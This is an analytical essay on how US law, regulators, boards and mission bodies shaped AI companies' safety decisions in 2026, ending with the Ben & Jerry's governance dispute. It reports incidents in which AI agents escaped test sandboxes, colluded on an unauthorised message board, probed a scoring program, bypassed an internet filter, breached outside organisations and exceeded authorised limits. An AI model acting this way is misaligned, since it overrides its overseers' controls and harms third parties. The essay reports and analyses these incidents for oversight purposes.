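Congress could displace state laws more securely. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have frozen state rules on how companies build AI systems for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to admit licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a company that released a model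 three months too early could owe about $90 million for one violation, which is more than the $1 million in California but less than the value of the $500 million contract.

The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers' risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Obernolte had not yet accepted her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Democrats will control both chambers from January and she may go ahead without him.

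At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that inconsistent state rules are costly, especially for small companies. The cost to small companies is a weak objection to these three laws, because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

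### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "self-policing", which no court can enforce. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, were among those who pledged to build strong internal controls, according to WDOV's *Feds Subpoena AI Firms Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump called the pledge "almost like a constitution".

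The accord also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, so it involves directors more directly than most of the state laws do. A board committee normally reports to the full board, so its independence would depend on who elects the directors. An auditor who reported to such a committee, rather than only to managers, could tell directors what managers had left out.

In October, a White House working group, the Super Intelligence Force, took a firmer line, calling it a national security duty rather than a voluntary step to report incidents and fix their causes. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't report an incident.

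Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to place outside evaluators inside their companies. An evaluator who works there every day could notice problems that an annual auditor would miss. Bank examiners have a similar advantage, and they also work for the government and have legal powers. But an AI company could withdraw its invitation to an evaluator who became inconvenient.

The evaluators' influence will depend on whom they can report to. If they report only to managers, the managers will know more but be no more accountable. At Anthropic, reporting directly to the trust could help trustees who lack the expertise to assess a disputed safety test. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could use an evaluator's findings to stop a release. A right to report to a regulator as well would be valuable if the trust or the committee did nothing.

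### Inquiries under consumer law

The FTC and most state attorneys general have questioned AI companies under consumer protection laws, which generally prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices.

New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general. Lyn (2026) reported that the subpoena demanded documents on advertising, user data, minors and older people, the company's policies, and its models' tendency to flatter users. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. The coalition also warned OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI that it could hold developers accountable for chatbots that encourage crimes.

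Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, considered the inquiry a material legal risk to OpenAI's planned listing. If OpenAI goes public, it will have to tell investors about legal proceedings that could seriously affect the business, so a consumer inquiry can also concern shareholders.

In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, alleging that they knowingly released an unsafe product. In October, eight attorneys general brought a consumer protection suit against the company, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. California and Delaware are also investigating OpenAI, and California has sued it.

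The FTC opened its own investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, covering safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget reported that the agency also wanted marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. The FTC had announced no charges against either company over these incidents when it issued the subpoenas.

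The demand for marketing materials makes sense because the FTC enforces the law against deception. If a company told customers that its models were secure while its staff knew otherwise, the agency could act without proving that the models were dangerous in general. Consumer law applies less easily to the Hugging Face break-in itself, because the victim was another company, not a user of OpenAI's product.

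The FTC can require executives to answer its questions in person, including executives whom shareholders cannot remove. But it usually obtains an order against a company first and seeks large penalties only if the company breaks that order, as in Facebook's privacy case. A first investigation may therefore impose new duties on a company without much immediate punishment.

### When shareholders must hear about an incident

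Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares. It requires listed companies to give investors the information they need to judge the risk, but it does not require them to make their products safer. Anthropic came under these rules when it went public, and OpenAI will too if it goes public.

American companies file quarterly and annual reports, and have to disclose only certain other events sooner, within four business days. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added serious cybersecurity incidents to these events. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so Anthropic would probably have to disclose that a thief had copied its most valuable model, but might not have to disclose that the model had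 broken into someone else's computers.

A company that chooses to speak also has to avoid half-truths. It could not praise its safety record while hiding an accident that made the praise misleading. If the consequences of an event are uncertain, courts weigh how likely they are against how large they would be, so even a small chance that regulators will withdraw the company's main model may be material.

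How much an accident matters to investors depends partly on the company's size. Property damage of $1 billion is enough for a catastrophe under the state laws, but it is only 0.07% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its listing. Even if the company had to pay for all of it, the payment alone might not matter much to investors, though lost customers and new restrictions could. Conversely, a share price collapse cannot turn an accident into a catastrophe under the California and New York laws, because they do not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

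Safety incident reports to California and New York are also confidential. Both states exempt them from public records laws, partly because details of an attack could help someone repeat it. California plans to publish anonymised totals from 2027, so investors cannot rely on either state to reveal that a particular company had an accident.

Confidentiality does not excuse the company from telling shareholders, because the state laws bar officials from releasing the report but generally let the company disclose the incident. If an incident is material, the company may have to tell investors that it happened and how it could affect the business, while withholding technical details that an attacker could use. The SEC's cybersecurity rule also allows a delay if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

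The two systems can give managers a reason to say less to both investors and regulators. Once managers tell a safety authority that an incident is critical, they will find it harder to tell investors that it was unimportant, so they might hesitate to classify it as critical, especially just before a share sale. Staff who know about a material incident are also barred from trading the company's shares until it is public. At Anthropic, where employees hold a large part of their wealth in stock, a long silence could be costly to them.

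If Anthropic warns buyers in a prospectus that its safeguards may fail and they later do, buyers will struggle to claim that the company hid the risk. The warning helps the company defend itself against shareholders but does not help the people harmed by the failure. Investors might demand a lower share price because of the risk, which would give managers some reason to reduce it. But investors could also accept the risk in return for high expected profits.

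A warning to investors may fail as a defence if the danger has already become real. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. Shareholders alleged that it already knew Cambridge Analytica had misused such data, and a federal appeals court allowed their claim to proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on the question. An AI company that describes a model's escape as only a possibility after one has happened could face a similar claim.

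Securities law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's quarterly and annual reports, and they can face criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a false one. That gives them a reason to make sure the people who write the reports hear about serious accidents.

### How regulators find out

Regulators depend heavily on information the companies supply. In California, the company writes the framework, runs or commissions the tests, decides whether it has had a critical incident, and sends the state a summary of the risks of using its models internally. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it keeps the originals for five years.

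An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how much a government can depend on a company's report. UA.News, citing a US State Department official, reported that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's website in August and another in May. The department had not processed any of them, and it might not have known that a model had filed them if Anthropic had not told it. The incident did little damage, but a more capable model could presumably cause harm through actions that also looked like ordinary human activity.

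SB 53 punishes false reports, but the state needs other evidence to know that a report is false. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a reasonable, honest mistake about a model's abilities is not a violation, though a deliberate falsehood could look much the same from outside. Employees can help the state tell the two apart, but the law's special whistleblower protection covers only those whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

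Officials can subpoena documents that a company has not volunteered, but they need to know what to ask for, and the company may resist, as Bonta accused OpenAI of doing. A court can eventually force the company to comply, but the company may release several more models before then.

From 2028, Illinois's auditors should improve the evidence, although they will mostly check whether a company has followed its own rules. The Commission's power to test models directly is the strongest tool. It needs the company to grant access, but it can fine a company that refuses.

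## Whose interests prevailed in actual safety decisions?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each delayed some work for safety reasons, although apparently no public authority had ordered them to. The delays whose length is known lasted weeks. Anthropic also withdrew a promise that might have forced it to stop for much longer, and it lost government business because it would not lift limits on how the military could use its models. Most of what is known about these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

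### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company was to pause development if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

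Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME article. The company may still delay a model, but Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that month that the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy also provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports with outside review.

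Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, so the directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who then held three of the board's six seats, must have supported it. Earlier versions of the policy required the company to consult the trustees about changes but did not give them a veto. Any advice the trustees gave is not public.

The change hurt Anthropic's reputation. Its leaders had long cited the pledge as evidence that they could resist commercial pressure, according to a TIME passage quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Investors benefited, whether or not any had asked for the change, because the company would no longer have to stop training indefinitely while its rivals sold new models.

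Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were racing ahead. GovAI describes this as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every leading developer does, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

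Suppose two developers each add a 0.5% chance of a disaster over the next year. If one stops, the total falls from about 1% to 0.5%, unless the other takes over its customers and accepts more risk to serve them. Stopping alone would then do some good but require a large sacrifice, and the good could disappear if the remaining developer were the more careless one. A single company can reasonably give this as an argument for continuing, but every company can make the same argument, and none will stop if they all accept it.

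Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The pledge could therefore restrain Anthropic only for as long as its directors wanted it to.

Apparently no regulator had asked for the change or tried to stop it. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it lets a company weaken its own framework. Anthropic kept revising the policy and had reached Version 3.4 by 8 July.

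### The Pentagon dispute

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it did not want them used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and barred it as a supplier.

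The government was both a customer and an authority. Like any customer, it could buy from someone else if it disliked Anthropic's terms, but it could also attach an official warning to the company that might put off other customers. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

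There is no public sign that Anthropic's board or trust voted on refusing the Pentagon's terms. The cost of the refusal is hard to see because the company was growing fast. Sales were $11.6 billion in April to June 2026, the first full quarter after Trump's order, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The refusal was therefore a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than it would have been for a company that depended on government contracts.

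Investors had an obvious interest in ending the dispute, but they valued Anthropic very highly despite it. The company's estimated valuation was $965 billion in May, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

In this case, the government wanted fewer restrictions than the company did. The democratic argument for the government's position is that elected officials, not Anthropic's unelected founders, normally decide which lawful tools the armed forces use. That argument better supports buying from another supplier than penalising Anthropic for its terms.

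The courts have disagreed about the penalty. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus in late October, it had asked the full court to rehear the case.

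### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack computers. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their test networks and break into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

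METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hindustan Times wrote that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

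OpenAI paused work in stages. On 7 August, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had a critical level of hacking ability, and had paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's September account, *Path to Astra*.

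Another agent got past a filter on its internet access during training on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI could have been responding to all of these incidents.

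OpenAI presented the pauses as the company's own decisions. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had the power to demand them, but there is no public evidence that it used this power.

The August pauses delayed OpenAI's research but did not stop it from releasing a flagship product. The company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after lifting the hold on its largest training run. The September pause was broader and had no fixed end. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

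Investors would normally want training to continue, but another break-in could expose the company to lawsuits and drive away customers. A careful board that cared only about long-term profit might have paused too. These decisions are therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's commitment to the public than a pause that clearly reduced the company's value would be.

No regulator is publicly known to have ordered the pauses, and the pauses did not satisfy regulators. Federal and state officials later demanded documents in September and October, and California sued the company in November.

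### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* attributes the decision to OpenAI without naming a person or committee.

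The decision was expensive because Anthropic had released a powerful new model, Claude Opus 5.5, only six days earlier. A month later, thezvi judged it clearly the best available. OpenAI therefore left a rival in the lead while it had a newer model of its own. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up any extra sales the improved version would have brought, a figure it has not published.

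OpenAI had filed confidentially for a share listing in June, and a new flagship would have helped it attract buyers. But delaying the listing weakened that pressure, because OpenAI did not have to explain a missing product to public investors that autumn. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that Sam Altman had called going public in 2026 "ill-advised" and that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. The Los Angeles Times attributed the delay to mounting safety risks.

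A model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, because a company that asks an agent to tidy its files does not want it to open the payroll system. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected strangers from another break-in, but it also protected OpenAI's customers and the income they provide. Outsiders cannot tell which mattered more to the people who decided.

Officials were asking OpenAI questions by then, but none is known to have told it to withhold the model. SB 53 may have had some influence, because OpenAI would have broken that law by releasing a model that its own framework ruled out.

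In early October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, according to The Next Web. A company can still use a model it withholds from the public, and the summer's incidents happened before release. At the end of October, thezvi was waiting for a version 6.2 of Astra, so OpenAI may have replaced the withheld model with a successor instead of repairing it for release.

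### Anthropic suspends tests and training

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computer systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

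The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning settings. It described both measures on 31 August in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Halting such tests harms safety as well as business, because they are one way a company learns what a model can do.

No one has publicly credited the trust or the board's safety and risk committee with the decision. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply around that time, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, but the suspension probably wasn't the main cause. thezvi blamed the slowdown on customers' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about data retention, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra.

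Anthropic was preparing to sell shares throughout this period and announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Anthropic, 2026). Prospective investors had reasons both to welcome a suspension and to worry about one. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the companies' ability to grow. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for serious safety incidents in the prospectus and to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases.

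The suspension apparently did not follow any official order. It did not delay Anthropic's products for long, since the company released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after its post. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent it a subpoena in October.

### Meta delays a Muse model

Much less is known about Meta's decision. In September Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He had a reason to draw attention to the delay, since he cited it while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

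Zuckerberg has the votes to impose such a delay on Meta's other shareholders, who had shown little interest in stronger AI oversight at the May meeting. No regulator is known to have asked for the delay, and its cost is not public. The nature of the danger is not public either, so outsiders cannot judge whether Meta fixed it before going ahead.

### The calls to slow development

Zuckerberg was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei had published on 12 September. Amodei proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whether or not others did. Altman agreed and made the same commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

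The essay followed public warnings from people inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned on 8 September and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, agreed with him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to Dagens PS' *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of this might be "PR and marketing" before the companies' listings.

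Shares in AI companies fell sharply after Amodei's call, so if the call was marketing, it did not work on the stock market at first. The fall is the clearest sign in any of these events of what investors wanted, although the shares were in other companies because Anthropic had not yet listed. Musk also had a financial interest in Anthropic's expansion, since Anthropic had agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceX.

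Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The company said the slowdown should apply to models that can fully automate AI research, not to current models. It expected developers to be able to train such models soon, and argued that today's safety measures would not be enough for them and that governments would have to take a larger role.

That explanation resolves the contradiction between the essay and the release of Opus 5.5, but a larger contradiction remains between the essay and the prospectus. The slowdown would apply to using AI to build better AI, a strategy the company tells investors it cannot do without.

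Other passages in the filing support thezvi's view that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive, and warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that did not adopt them. More than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic would not necessarily lose that much revenue if it stopped releasing models for six months, because customers might keep using older models, especially if rivals had stopped too. But nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, who could leave quickly if rivals kept releasing new ones.

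Both the essay and the prospectus describe coordination as necessary for a general slowdown and moving too fast as a danger to the public. The prospectus also treats moving too slowly as a danger to shareholders. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". The filing acknowledges that new models may develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

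Anthropic left itself some freedom to disappoint investors. It warned them that its governance structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. An investor who sued over a costly delay would have to contend with that warning. But the warning does not commit Anthropic to slowing down, and Anthropic does not disclose in the filing how much it spends on safety. In a separate post, the company said safety accounted for 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development in a sample week in July.

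Coordination had also become less likely. Trump called the supposed dangers a "hoax", and the accord he and the companies signed at the end of September was voluntary. That month, Amodei told the United Nations that "no company and no nation can manage this alone". For now, the voluntary accord leaves Anthropic free to continue at its rivals' speed.

### The decisions compared

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Known cost | Official demand beforehand | Interest it mainly served |
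| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Amodei and the board, unanimously | Reputation | None known | Investors', by letting training continue |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (February) | The company; no board or trust vote known | Federal business; a supply-chain designation | Yes, for fewer restrictions | Its stated mission, over a large customer |
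| OpenAI pauses training (August and September) | The company; no committee role known | At least two weeks of some training in August; open-ended in September | Inquiries, but no known order to pause | The public's, and investors' interest in avoiding another break-in |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The company; no committee role known | Sales of a new model while a rival led | Inquiries, but no known order to withhold it | The public's and customers' |
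| Anthropic suspends some tests and training (July to August) | The company; no board or trust role known | Several weeks of some training | No known order | The public's, and investors' interest in avoiding another break-in |
| Meta delays a Muse model (by September) | Probably Zuckerberg or managers under him | Not published | None known | The public's, by Zuckerberg's account |

The Pentagon dispute was the only case in which an official had demanded a particular outcome before the company decided, and Anthropic refused. The other decisions followed no known order, but officials may have influenced some of them. The FTC's inquiry into the industry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to a September Axios report, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the break-in in early September, before OpenAI's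 broader pause and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

An inquiry can change a company's behaviour without ordering anything, because managers know they may have to explain what they did after the first accident. OpenAI would have struggled to defend a third month of unchanged training to a judge. This pressure contributed less to the August pauses than to the September ones, since fewer officials were publicly involved, but even in August the company's lawyers could expect an investigation.

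The companies' willingness to pause on their own also weakens the argument Anthropic made in February. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in the summer without waiting for all their rivals to do the same, and both released leading models within weeks. They could pause briefly because they expected to catch up. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards test their resolve by asking the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the continuing computing bills and the effect on executives' pay. OpenAI's pause of two weeks and Anthropic's of several weeks were both much shorter than that.

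### Did a mission body make the difference?

None of the six cases shows a mission body or a board safety committee overruling executives. In the one case where the board's vote is public, the board agreed with the chief executive. At OpenAI, the foundation's committee had the power to require the pauses and to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The public facts don't show whether it used that power privately, whether managers acted first because they expected it to, or whether it played no part.

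OpenAI had already paused training in August, before Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on 9 September. It took its broader decisions after he joined, but it also had a new incident to respond to, so the timing does not show whether his arrival influenced them.

Better evidence would include minutes showing that the committee refused a release managers had proposed, or a former director's testimony about a disagreement, like Helen Toner's account of earlier disputes with Altman. California's lawsuit may make such documents public, because the state has sued the foundation as well as the business.

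Anthropic's current policy gives the trust one new opportunity to influence safety decisions, by withholding its approval. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival AI systems already create much of the danger, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, according to Sharma. Anthropic used similar reasoning to drop its pledge.

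The rule relies on managers to recognise when they are making this kind of argument. They could avoid it by claiming that their safeguards are good enough on their own, and trustees without expertise in AI safety might not be able to judge this claim. The rule is also part of a policy that Anthropic has revised several times in a year. The trust's more permanent rights are in a trust agreement, which outside shareholders can enforce only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Investors who first bought shares at the November 2026 listing could not qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement.

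### Decisions that nobody sees

Six decisions at three companies are too few to show how such companies usually behave, and five of the six come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies also chose most of what the public knows about these decisions. OpenAI has more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that a manager asked for one and was refused. METR's investigation of the break-in is a partial exception, because outsiders examined the agents' behaviour, but it concerned the accident more than the decisions that followed.

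The largest gap in what is publicly known concerns the releases that went ahead. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within about three weeks of each other in September, while OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Staff may have had no serious objections to any of them, or they may have asked for more time and been refused. If a company released nine models over its safety team's objections and withheld a tenth, the public might learn about the team's objections only in the tenth case.

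## What happened when someone other than investors appointed directors?

Mission bodies at AI companies have a short, mostly private record, but older companies have a longer one. Since the early nineteenth century, charities, governments and sometimes the directors themselves have chosen board members at companies with outside investors. Lawsuits, share prices and official inquiries show much of what these appointees did.

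### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield opened an ice cream parlour in Vermont in 1978 and used the business to campaign for political causes. By 1999 the share price of their company, Ben & Jerry's, had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods group Unilever (2000) announced a $326 million bid for the company, which had yearly sales of $237 million. To win, Unilever agreed to share control of the company with a board whose members it could not choose.

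*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms of Unilever's agreement with Ben & Jerry's. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's finances and operations and held one of Unilever's two seats on the 11-member board. The other nine directors were independent and elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove an independent director. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged the brand's integrity. If Unilever broke the agreement, two directors could sue at Unilever's expense, according to Food Online (2000).

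For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the board's *Verified Complaint* (2022) in a later lawsuit, the chief executive proposed in 2008 to close the company's first factory, in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected because closing it would hurt the local economy, and Unilever kept it open. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, directors whom the owner had not chosen changed an important business decision. The complaint also quotes a Unilever lawyer who helped design the arrangement as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The lawyer thought the arrangement would last.

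### The decision on sales in the West Bank

In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territory such as the West Bank. It planned to let the licence of its Israeli distributor, Avi Zinger, expire at the end of 2022. Zinger could not just stop selling in the settlements, because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers based on where they live. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the independent directors told NBC they had not agreed to it.

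Fried and Reiter argue that the board exceeded its powers, because the historical mission covered matters such as sustainable farming and charitable giving, and the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan". But the complaint describes a broader history, including a 1990 newspaper advertisement opposing the American military campaign over Kuwait. Unilever also said publicly in 2021 that it had "always recognised the right of the brand and its independent Board" to decide such questions.

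The announcement led to boycotts of both companies, lawsuits in Israel and the United States, and an investigation by Israel's competition authority. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and several ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's shares. New York State's fund held $111 million of them. The states' sales totaled almost $1 billion, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

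In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued Unilever and settled in December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to later spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or for the direct benefit of the farmers.

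The directors took Unilever back to court in November 2024, accusing it of blocking the donations, breaking its promise about the almonds and censoring statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims, and an arbitrator had already found that it was reasonable to refuse Mittal's first choices of charity. In 2025, after a dispute over an audit, Unilever stopped paying the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year.

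Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum set a nine-year limit on the terms of Ben & Jerry's independent directors and counted the years they had already served, which ended the terms of Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, six of the eight board members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

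Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) disputes the accusations that preceded Mittal's removal. One was that she wasted resources, for example by objecting to new recipes she thought would lower the products' quality. The document also points out that the 2000 agreement restricts Unilever's power to remove independent directors. The former directors asked the court to let them challenge Magnum's new rules.

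On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed large parts of Ben & Jerry's suit against Unilever, Claims Journal reported in *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Several claims about money and control of the company survived. Days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reported that co-founder Ben Cohen considered the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement.

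### Can guardians defeat their own mission?

Critics usually say mission bodies do too little, because founders, investors and staff all press for profit. Fried and Reiter argue these bodies may also do too much. They call such directors self-appointed guardians, because they choose their own successors and can override investors. A goal like benefiting society is too open-ended for a company to reward progress towards it, and nobody can remove the guardians for pursuing it badly. The guardians can therefore impose large costs on investors while achieving the opposite of what they intended, a combination Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

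They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board fired Sam Altman in 2023. The firing endangered the investors' money, and Altman ended up back in charge. Two researchers with a reputation for caution, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies.

In their view, OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk, because the foundation's directors still choose their own successors and still control the business. Other shareholders did gain the right to remove up to a third of the business's directors in any 12 months, if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation agree. But the foundation then fills the empty seats, and could choose people who hold the same views.

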